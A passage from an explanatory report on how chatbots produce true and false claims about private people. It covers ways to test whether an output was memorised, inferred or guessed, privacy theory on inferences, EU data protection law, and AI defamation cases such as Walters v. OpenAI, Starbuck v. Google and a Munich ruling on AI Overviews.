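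Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports a test of factual questions on 41 topics without web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0% of all questions (with 57% right and 43% refused) to 21.5% (with 78.5% right and none refused). It declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and scored nearly the same.

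Web search can lower the hallucination rate a lot. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5 reports a rate of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, with browsing on, on FActScore, a test based on biographies. This can't be compared directly with PersonQA, because it measures errors per claim and a biography contains many claims. If each biography made 30 claims, and each claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, about a quarter of biographies would contain at least one false claim. Search also helps only if there is information to find, and there may be very little about a man like Holmen.

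None of these figures gives a current error rate for claims about private people. A user can get a better idea by testing the chatbot in question.

### A control with invented names

The invented people from the test for memorisation can also show whether a chatbot's confidence means anything. Staufer and Morehouse, for example, compared GPT-4o's confidence for famous, ordinary and invented people. A small version needs only a chatbot and a spreadsheet:

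1. Write one question about the real person, and ask for a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Invent 19 names of the same origin and sex that sound about equally common. Search for each one, and replace any that belongs to somebody well known.
3. Turn off web search and memory. Ask about each of the 20 names ten times, in a new conversation each time, with everything except the name unchanged.
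4. For each name, record the answers, the number of refusals, the average stated confidence and how many answers agree.
5. Compare the real name with the invented ones.

The results for Anna Berg might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Anna Berg | The 19 invented names | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | Norwegian 10 times, 95% confident | Norwegian 10 times each, 93–96% confident | Population guess |
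| Birthday | 10 different days, 60% confident | 8 to 10 different days each, 55–65% confident | Fabrication |
| Employer | The same hospital 9 times, 90% confident | No employer more than 4 times, 50–75% confident | Memorised |

The chatbot gives 95% confidence for Anna's first language, but it gives the same figure for invented women, so the figure doesn't show that it knows anything about Anna in particular. If it is also 60% confident about the birthdays of people who don't exist, its 60% confidence in Anna's birthday is no reason to believe the date.

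Only Anna's employer stands out from the controls. If the tester had chosen agreement as the score beforehand, the p-value would be 1/20, or 5%, because Anna ranked above all 19 invented names. That is modest evidence, and the tester should repeat the test with more names before relying on it.

Refusals should be recorded in a separate column. Farquhar and colleagues could treat "unknown" as a sign of uncertainty, but a chatbot may decline to discuss a real private person because of its privacy rules. If it declines eight times for Anna and never for the invented women, it may have recognised her name, but the refusals don't show whether it has the fact.

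A chatbot's high confidence about the real name can also come from familiarity with the name alone, as in the Karpathy example. To check, the tester can ask a question about Anna that no training document is likely to answer, such as what she ate for breakfast on her tenth birthday. If the chatbot answers this as confidently as it names her employer, its confidence about the employer probably comes from the familiar name rather than from information about her job.

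## Assessing the harm when the output is true

Suppose Anna Berg, who is 62, applies for a job as a bus driver. The employer asks a chatbot about her, and it replies that she has high blood pressure, which is true. The checks described so far could point to any of these origins:

- The chatbot memorised an old forum post that she signed with her full name.
- It inferred the condition from her emails, which the employer had pasted in. They mention a low-salt diet and the readings she takes every morning.
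- It guessed from her age, which the employer had typed in. Suppose that 60% of women of 62 have high blood pressure.

Anna may lose the job in any of the three cases, but the origin of the output affects how much the employer has learned about her and what she can do about it.

### What to measure

Assessing the harm starts with what the employer learned beyond what was already easy to find. A ten-minute search for Anna's name without the chatbot gives an estimate. If the forum post is among the first results, the chatbot only saved the employer some time. If the post disappeared years ago, the employer learned something that was hidden in practice. In the email case, the employer already had the evidence but may not have noticed what it meant. The population guess added only a general fact about women of 62.

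The next step is to estimate how certain the employer can be. If 30% of all applicants have high blood pressure, the employer's estimate for Anna should start there. The forum post might raise it to 95%, the emails to 85% and her age to 60% (the first two figures are invented). But the chatbot may use the same unqualified sentence in each case, and an employer who believes it will be equally sure each time. It is therefore worth recording both how much certainty the evidence supports and how certain a reader is likely to be.

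Sensitivity depends on the person as well as the type of fact. Revealing a home address is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The recipient matters too, since Anna's doctor should know her blood pressure but her employer perhaps shouldn't. If Anna ran the search herself and only she has seen the answer, it hasn't revealed anything to others yet, though they might get the same answer by asking the same question.

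Finally, the harm depends on what the recipient can do with the claim. An employer can reject the person it describes, and an insurer can charge them more. Even a weak guess can be useful as a lead, because the employer can ask the person about it and watch how they react.

### The dispute over population guesses

Researchers disagree about whether a correct guess about someone, based on population patterns, invades that person's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and seven colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it doesn't. All ten work on differential privacy or cryptography, and Dwork co-invented differential privacy.

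They were responding to a US census study by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new method might not protect privacy universally.

Bun and colleagues reply with the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that he smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. Researchers established the link before he was born, so they can't have violated his privacy. To conclude otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack". The census predictions likewise describe a general pattern, how names and places relate to ethnicity, and a person who moves house may get a different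 prediction.

One could assess privacy harm by comparing what an observer knows about a person before and after seeing the published data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this comparison counts every general discovery as a privacy violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. Differential privacy instead compares results obtained with and without the person's own record.

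Graham Cormode gives more weight to the before-and-after comparison, and Jayaraman and Evans adopt his position. If general patterns in a model let someone infer a person's details more accurately, he considers that a privacy risk even if the model was not trained on that person's record. Jayaraman and Evans add that such an inference is harmless "science" only when the attacker already knows the patterns.

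In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 law article, Wachter and Mittelstadt also focus on the effect on the person. They argue that people have some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations use it to evaluate them. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

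#### The two positions applied to Anna

When the chatbot guesses from Anna's age, it would give the same answer if her blood pressure were normal, as it is for 40% of women aged 62. An employer who already knew the 60% figure would learn nothing from it. So the guess is hard to describe as a leak of Anna's medical history, which supports Bun and colleagues.

But this employer didn't know the figure. The estimate for Anna rose from 30% to 60%, and she lost the job. Keeping her diagnosis secret couldn't have prevented that, which supports Cormode's view that general patterns can put a person at risk.

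The healthy women would also lose the job, although they had no diagnosis to reveal. The employer judged them, like Anna, by their age. That may be unfair or illegal discrimination, and it would be just as unfair if the guess were wrong.

Each comparison therefore suits a different complaint. To find out whether the developer's use of her data exposed her, Anna should compare models trained with and without that data. To find out whether the answer hurt her, she should compare what the employer believed and did before and after reading it.

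Castelluccia (2016) takes a middle position. He accepts "public" inferences, which rest on a large population, and wants to prevent "private" ones, which rest on one person or a small group. On this view, learning how someone differs from the population is a breach, so outliers need the most protection. That works well for a 25-year-old with high blood pressure, but a breach doesn't require an unusual value. If the chatbot memorised Anna's forum post, it exposed her even though her blood pressure is typical for her age.

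#### When general knowledge gives a diagnosis

General knowledge can also reveal a fact about one person almost with certainty. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) gives the example of Smith, who tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he now knows Smith's diagnosis, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing.

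The textbook fact that people on dialysis have kidney failure is as general as the link between smoking and cancer. But Smith wouldn't be on dialysis if his kidneys worked, so he had already revealed the kidney failure when he told Tom about the dialysis. By the counterfactual test, the claim about his kidneys is an inference from evidence. The claim about Anna's blood pressure is a population guess because it is based on her age, which would be the same whatever her blood pressure.

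Mainz argues that Tom hasn't violated Smith's right to privacy. Under his *Inference Principle*, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Smith disclosed his treatment voluntarily, Tom read the textbook legitimately, and it is hard to see how combining the two could wrong Smith. Mainz quotes two philosophers who disagree, Rumbold and Wilson. They think that an inference from information people have made public can violate their privacy.

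The principle would give chatbot companies only limited protection. It doesn't clear a company that obtained the original information illegitimately, and Mainz is willing to concede that this often happens. He also distinguishes having a thought from acting on it, and a chatbot that tells an employer its conclusion about Anna's health has acted on it.

### Whether a lucky guess invades privacy

If a chatbot with no information about Anna happens to give her real birthday, whether she has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is. Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* explains the *epistemic account*, on which people have privacy about a fact when others lack epistemic access to it. On this account, reading someone's diary diminishes their privacy because the reader learns facts about them.

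Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, argues that a lucky guess about someone leaves their privacy intact. If he had killed his cat and someone came to believe this by pure luck, he would still have his privacy, because that person would have no good reason for the belief. But a belief can reduce privacy even when it falls well short of knowledge. In another of his examples, Bill confides in a compulsive liar, who for once tells the truth when passing the secret on to John. John can't know the secret from such an unreliable source, yet Blaauw holds that Bill has lost a little privacy.

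A chatbot's answer can fit either case. When an error-prone chatbot repeats a fact it memorised, the reader is in John's position, because they have learned a real secret from a poor source. When it picks a birthday at random and gets it right, the reader is like the person who guessed about the cat. The two answers may look identical, so the reader can't tell which case applies without testing the chatbot.

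Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, agree that a belief must have some warrant before it diminishes privacy, and note that few philosophers would say a belief that came from a vivid dream does so. They add that seeing something can diminish privacy without any belief. In their example, a drunk man X-rays a safe, sees a nude photograph of the safe's owner and dismisses it as a hallucination, but the owner has still lost privacy. By the same reasoning, if an image generator reproduces a private photograph from its training data, a viewer who thinks the image is invented has still seen the real person.

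### Which inferences people accept

We can't learn what people mind from philosophical accounts. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to look at inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants uploaded their histories to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and used a language model to infer further details about their identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals.

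Each participant rated 12 inferences, two from each of these categories. In each category, the participant chose one that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One inference was missing, which left 215 in total. Participants rated them from 1 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities, then explained their views in interviews and sketches.

They were mostly comfortable, with an average of about 4 out of 5, and more curious than distressed. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. Comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was intrusive, surprising or both:

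| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratings for intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. Fifteen of the accurate inferences (9%) were uncomfortable, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, participants called 5% of GPT-4o's correct answers a privacy violation. The two studies asked different questions, so the difference may not mean much.

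Comfort varied most by recipient. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person. Each recipient came with its own purpose, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose. People were also less comfortable with the use of inferences about relationships than about interests (3.11 versus 4.17 when the AI company used them).

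The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People willing to upload their chat histories may be unusually relaxed about privacy, while the tool's bias toward sensitive inferences probably lowered the comfort ratings. Monteiro and colleagues also didn't ask about employers, insurers or former partners, who could do more harm with an inference than most advertisers.

### How EU law treats inferred data

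The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a chatbot's statement about Anna's health, whether the chatbot memorised, inferred or guessed it.

Even when data protection law covers an inference, it doesn't guarantee strong rights over it. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct, delete and object to them are much weaker in practice. They trace this to the EU's Court of Justice, which had mostly used data protection law to check the data used in a decision and left challenges to the decision itself to other laws. In *Nowak* (2017), for example, the Court accepted that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but held that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam.

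The Court has since taken a broad view of sensitive inferences. The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's health, sexual orientation or certain other matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which declarations of interests were published online, including partners' names. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so the stricter rules apply. In case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. Data can therefore count as sensitive even when the inference from them is uncertain.

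Anna's emails about her diet and daily readings would probably count as health data on this approach. Her age is a harder case because age is statistically linked to many illnesses, and if any such link were enough, almost all personal data would be health data. Neither judgment sets the limit.

#### Whether a model holds personal data

A separate dispute is whether the GDPR applies to a trained model before it outputs anything. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that not all models trained on personal data can be treated as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting training subjects' personal data out of it is insignificant, both by direct extraction and through ordinary prompts. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering all the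 means someone is reasonably likely to use.

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, takes the opposing view. It argues that a model's weights encode relations between words and contain no records to look up. It concludes that privacy harm arises when a model outputs something or someone uses the output, and that regulators should focus there. The brief notes that US federal privacy laws mostly work this way already. It also emphasises how rarely models repeat training text, citing 604 confirmed extractions in more than 600,000 GPT-2 outputs.

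However, the average rate can be low even when there is a serious leak about one person. ICLE also classes phone numbers as highly predictable text, which is true of their format but not of an unknown person's digits.

In practice, the two positions partly agree. Under the EDPB's test, a model's status depends largely on what people can get out of it, and ICLE also regards outputs as the main risk. But under the EDPB's approach, a developer may have duties towards Anna before anyone asks about her, while ICLE would wait for a disclosure or misuse.

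#### Changes to the definition of personal data

In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's bank resolution authority, the Court held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people concerned but not for one that can't. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a test of this kind into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. An AI developer might have used that test to argue that it can't identify anyone from its model's weights.

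The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it didn't match the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. By May 2026 the member states had dropped it from their draft, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The blog is critical of how broadly regulators have interpreted the GDPR.

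On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

### Matching the remedy to the origin

Anna's options depend on how the chatbot produced the claim:

| Origin | Remedy | How to check that it worked |
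|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Remove the fact from the training data or the model, and block it in the meantime | Repeat the matched comparison |
| Inferred from her own traces | Limit who can use the inference and how long anyone keeps it | Ask again in a new conversation, and check the stored notes |
| Population guess | Block such claims about everyone, or forbid decisions based on them | Ask about invented people with the same traits |

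#### Memorised facts

If the chatbot memorised her forum post, the developer can delete the post and every copy of it before training the next model. Deleting the original web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. *Unlearning* tries to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, but ICLE describes the methods as immature. They can make the model worse at other tasks or leave some of the information in place.

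An output filter is quicker than unlearning or retraining, but a differently worded prompt may get past it. If unlearning or retraining has worked, Anna's true details should score no higher than the controls usually do in a matched comparison. A refusal to give the details isn't enough to show that it worked.

#### Inferences from a person's own traces

Deleting training data won't help if the chatbot drew its conclusion from Anna's emails. The employer could delete the emails, but may have a good reason to keep them. Restrictions on use are more practical. The employer could bar its recruitment software from inferring health, for example, or keep such inferences away from the people who decide whom to hire.

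Monteiro and colleagues suggest controls at three stages for chatbots that build profiles of their users. Users could accept or reject an inference when the system makes it. They could later correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Finally, they could approve each outside recipient and purpose separately. Users would need to see the messages behind each inference to make these decisions. Asking for permission every time could burden them, and Monteiro and colleagues do not settle how to balance control against that burden.

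Deleting a stored inference may also work only temporarily, because the chatbot can draw the same conclusion again if the original messages remain available. To prevent this, the user needs to delete those messages too or prohibit that kind of inference.

#### Population guesses

Deleting Anna's data can't stop a population guess, because the guess doesn't depend on her data. The model learned from millions of other people that high blood pressure is common at 62, so it would give the same answer when someone typed in her age even if everything about her were removed. Jayaraman and Evans's tests on Texas patients showed that neither differentially private training nor removing individual records would reliably prevent this.

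Removing the general pattern from the model would stop the guess, but it would also make the model less useful to doctors and to Anna. A better option is to stop the chatbot from making claims about a named person's health without evidence. This rule has to cover everyone, because if the chatbot refused to discuss blood pressure only for women who have the condition, each refusal would reveal a diagnosis.

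Under such a rule, an employer could still look up the same statistics and reject Anna because of her age. Only limits on the decision itself, such as discrimination law or the justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to give in advance, can prevent that. So Anna's strongest complaint about a correct population guess is usually against whoever acted on it.

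## Assessing the harm when the output is false

Suppose the chatbot had instead told the employer that Anna Berg lost her licence in 2019 for drink-driving, and this never happened. She still doesn't get the job. If we measured the harm by what the output revealed about her, it would be zero, because the employer has learned nothing about her.

### Estimating the damage

The harm from a false claim depends on what people would do if they believed it. A false claim that someone has a drink-driving ban would harm a bus driver far more than a translator.

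The harm also depends on whether anyone actually believed the output. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, had described him as a sex offender. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with the text and cancelled his concert, though it later apologised publicly. There is rarely such clear evidence that someone believed a false output. An employer who turns down an applicant, for example, seldom explains why.

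It is best to estimate spread and repetition together. Suppose the chatbot tells the drink-driving story in 2% of its answers about Anna, and 50 people ask about her. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If Anna hears a rumour and asks the chatbot ten times herself, she has an 82% chance of not seeing the story. Her failure to find it is therefore poor evidence that nobody else saw it.

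Denying a false claim can also force a person to reveal private facts. Anna could show the employer her driving record, but that might also reveal an old speeding fine she had no duty to mention. Someone with a false diagnosis may have to produce real medical records. To complain about the false answer about Holmen, noyb had to confirm publicly that Holmen has three sons.

Partial denials reveal information too. If a chatbot lists three illnesses and Anna denies two, people will infer that she has the third. She can prevent this by refusing to comment on any of them, but then the false claims go uncorrected. And some accusations can't be refuted with a document, since no office certifies that a person has never been accused of anything.

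### What the courts have decided

#### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation that both men had ties to. ChatGPT falsely said the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

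The court gave three independent reasons, as Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length:

- **No defamatory meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen its warnings. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact without checking.
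- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was negligent in itself, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. As a public figure he also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
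- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reported.

Goldman thinks we can learn little from such a weak case. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. The court's first reason depends heavily on Riehl's scepticism. The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a reader believes the answer and someone loses work over it, as MacIsaac did.

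#### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his claim against Google, which the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss on 24 July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). He is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI tools allegedly gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google doesn't argue that any of them are true.

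At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win, so it decided little about AI. It didn't rule on whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the motion that it can. It also didn't decide whether Google's warnings to users protect the company, because the warnings weren't in the record.

Some of the evidence is chatbot output. Starbuck says that Google's AI generated text stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he can't claim the chatbot habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. The judge answered that this output might be true and that Google could contest it later.

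That is a low standard. Under the tests in the earlier sections, the figure is most likely a fabrication unless the software had access to Google's usage logs, because a model's weights contain no count of the people who have read its answers. Asking the chatbot the same question about invented activists would show whether it produces equally precise numbers for them, and the logs could settle the matter.

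Starbuck's earlier complaints are better evidence. He contacted Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and its legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 answers came two days after the second letter. If the letters described the same accusations, they could help prove that people at Google knew of the problem. But the letters' contents aren't in the record, and they can't have quoted the 22 answers, which came later.

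In Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, the court treats the 2023 answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, only as background that might support a finding of malice. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports instead that Google could be liable for what Bard produced.

The list of answers also shows how a false story can persist while its details change. Four of the 22 place Starbuck at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. At least nine involve sexual misconduct, but the accusers are variously "multiple women", at least eight women, and a minor. Starbuck chose which answers to sue over, so the list can't show how often the tools repeated each claim. His earlier lawsuit against Meta over the same riot accusation may have contributed to that claim, since news coverage of the suit put his name next to the riot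 shortly before Google's tools did.

#### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went furthest, ordering Google on 28 May to stop making a set of claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google's autocomplete had suggested a search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", and the AI Overview had answered "yes". The overview described subscription traps and unexpected bills, and linked to a law firm's warning about a different business.

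The court rejected Google's argument that it was only summarising other people's pages. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made connections that none of the linked pages made. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since the linked pages had never made the accusation.

The Munich court also rejected the argument that users can check the links. A reader who sees a complete and confident answer has no particular reason to check it, and the feature would be of little use if everyone had to. The Georgia court took nearly the opposite view, but it was considering a journalist who already distrusted ChatGPT, while the Munich court was considering an ordinary person in a hurry.

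The burden of proof depended on how damaging the claim was. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. But the court didn't consider it damaging to say that the publisher worked with a debt collector, so the publisher had to prove that claim false. The publisher lost on that point because its sworn statement didn't mention the debt collector. Such a statement is safer if it denies each false claim separately.

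The publisher won on eight of its ten points. It lost one because the judges found no sentence in either overview about selling subscriptions dishonestly and collecting debts, but the screenshot reproduced in the judgment ends with almost exactly those words.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The German law firm SKW Schwarz sees the same rule in a second decision that used different reasoning. Under that rule, a provider is in principle liable as the author of an output if people understand it as the provider's own statement. The Munich order is an interim injunction, which doesn't require fault and awards no damages. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice.

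Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). It described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

#### Other disputes

Most of the other well-known disputes ended without a ruling on the central question. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) found that no court had awarded damages in five of them as of 15 November 2026. Starbuck settled with Meta in August 2025 and became an adviser to the company. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is still suing Google over an overview that said the state's attorney general was prosecuting it. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as convicted in a bribery scandal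 that he had exposed. He dropped his claim mainly because of the cost.

MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case on 29 July, 105.9 The Region (2026) reports. His claim would have tested the point that Walters left open. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, he argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the overview, which covers other people passing it on.

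### The duty of accuracy

Data protection law offers another route that doesn't depend on harm to reputation. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In April 2024 noyb used these rules on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. A wrong birthday would rarely be defamatory, but it is still inaccurate personal data.

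| | US defamation | German injunction | GDPR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the claim be damaging? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Must others have seen it? | Yes | Yes, or be likely to | No |
| Must the company be at fault? | Yes | No | Not for a correction |
| Can companies use it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual result | Damages | A ban on repeating the claim | Correction or erasure, sometimes a fine |

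The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the Munich publisher couldn't rely on it. Holmen is a natural person, so he can bring a complaint under it without having to show that any reader believed the murder story.

How accurate an output must be depends on what the data are for. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in 2024 that a tool for writing fiction needs less accuracy than one that people use as a source of facts. A company's argument that its chatbot merely generates likely text is therefore weak if it presents the product as a way to find things out. The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce concluded in May 2024 that warning users about errors helps but doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule. Similar warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in the US state of Georgia.

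### Invented details that belong to somebody

A false claim about one person or company can harm another. In June 2025 the Guardian's *WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user's number* described a man who asked Meta's assistant for the helpline of the rail company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a property executive in Oxfordshire who had no connection with the railway.

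A random UK mobile number has about an 11% chance of being in use. There are 800 million possible numbers, since each has nine digits after the initial 07 and two of the ten ranges are set aside for pagers and personal numbers. Roughly 90 million mobile subscriptions are active, according to figures from the telecoms regulator Ofcom. Two of the remaining eight ranges are hardly used, and a chatbot that imitates real numbers will mostly avoid them, which raises the chance to about 15%. If it invents a new number for each of 1,000 users, between 110 and 150 of the numbers will belong to somebody. If it gives all of them the same number and that number is in use, one stranger may get 1,000 calls.

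The WhatsApp number may not have been random. Meta told the Guardian that the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the rail company's helpline. Suppose that 5 million of the 800 million possible numbers appear on public web pages (an invented figure). A random guess would then produce a published number only about 0.6% of the time, so the fact that this one was published suggests the model memorised it. The shared digits are consistent with the model starting to output the helpline number and then switching to another number from its training data. In that case, the answer gave the wrong helpline but reproduced the executive's real number, and he could also complain about that exposure.

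The assistant gave several conflicting explanations of where the number came from. These are generated text, like the confessions in Starbuck's case, and are very weak evidence of its source.

Names are even more likely than numbers to match the wrong person. An invented crime attached to a common name will seem to describe many real people, and a reader who searches for the name may assume it refers to one of them, as happened to the two Steve Groves after the Minneapolis shooting. Mix-ups also occur when every source is accurate. The Munich overview attached warnings about one business to another with a similar name, and a later version included a note not to confuse the two. A namesake's criminal record could also explain the overview about MacIsaac, but the published reports of his lawsuit don't establish whether it does.

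Searching for the distinctive details without the name can reveal a mix-up. If the conviction, date and town all match somebody else, the claim is probably true of that person. The person complaining should then ask the company to distinguish between the two people, and shouldn't publicise the other person's record.

### Fake intimate images

"Nudification" software takes an ordinary photograph of a clothed person and produces a nude image that keeps the real face but has an invented body. By the counterfactual test, the image reveals nothing about the person's actual body, because the software would have drawn much the same body if the real one had been different.

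The picture can do harm even if it is inaccurate and nobody believes it. Classmates who know a picture is fake can still pass it round to humiliate the girl in it. An "AI-generated" label corrects the false claim, but her face is still in a sexual picture she never agreed to. Denying the picture is especially hard on her, because the surest way to prove that the body isn't hers would be to show what her body looks like.

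Defamation law is poorly suited to fake intimate images, since a fake labelled as one makes no false statement of fact. Some newer laws address these images directly. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish them without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Its definition covers only fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture, so it may not cover crude ones.

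The EU has also banned nudification apps under its AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). This can prevent some pictures from being made, but it doesn't remove existing ones.

### True details that support false ones

Suppose the chatbot's full answer was that Anna Berg is 62, lives in Bergen, has driven buses for 20 years and lost her licence in 2019 for drink-driving. The employer checks the town and the 20 years, finds both correct and believes the rest.

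The correct town and the 20 years are no evidence about the ban, because the employer had pasted Anna's CV into the chat, and even a chatbot that invented the ban would get those details right. If the employer started out thinking a real record and a made-up answer equally likely, the chance of a real record should stay at 50%. The details would be evidence if the CV had not been in the chat. If a made-up answer would then get each detail right one time in five, two correct details would multiply the odds of a real record by 25 and raise its chance to 96%.

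It is a mistake to treat a model's answer as a single record with one origin. An answer can mix true and false details even when the model has no CV to draw on, because guesses based on what is common in a population are often correct. In the Holmen answer, the correct home town and number of sons made the murder claims more disturbing, but not more likely to be true.

Correct details also do harm by showing whom the false claim is about. "Anna Berg lost her licence" could refer to many women, but adding her age, town and job leaves little doubt. In Delaware, a defamation claim requires a statement that refers to the claimant, so the same details can help her in court.

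Invented sources can also make a false claim more credible. Starbuck alleges that Google's tools made up sources for their accusations, and the Delaware court noted that inventing sources can support a finding of malice. A reader should check that each source exists, concerns the right person and supports the claim. The law firm's page in the Munich case was real, but it didn't mention the publisher.

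### Why one false answer is hard to correct

A chatbot's false claim is harder to correct than a false newspaper story, because the chatbot writes each answer afresh and there is no single text to fix. Its weights contain no entry for "Anna Berg, driving record" that an engineer could change, and if the model fabricated the ban, there is no training document to delete either.

A filter that blocks Anna Berg's name also blocks correct information about her and about everyone else with that name. In noyb's birthday case, OpenAI similarly said it couldn't correct the date and could only block answers in a way that would affect everything about the person. According to 報新聞, a newer version of ChatGPT described Hood differently, while the older one returned an error message when users asked about him.

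A narrower filter could block only the drink-driving claim, but another wording may get past it, as can also happen when the blocked claim is true. Retraining the model to deny the claim may change other answers, and may not work for questions the training didn't cover.

Answers based on a web search are easier to fix. The Munich court pointed out that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors. Checking whether the linked page mentions the publisher would have caught the main error. Such a check can't help when the model answers from its weights alone, as ChatGPT probably did about Holmen in 2024.

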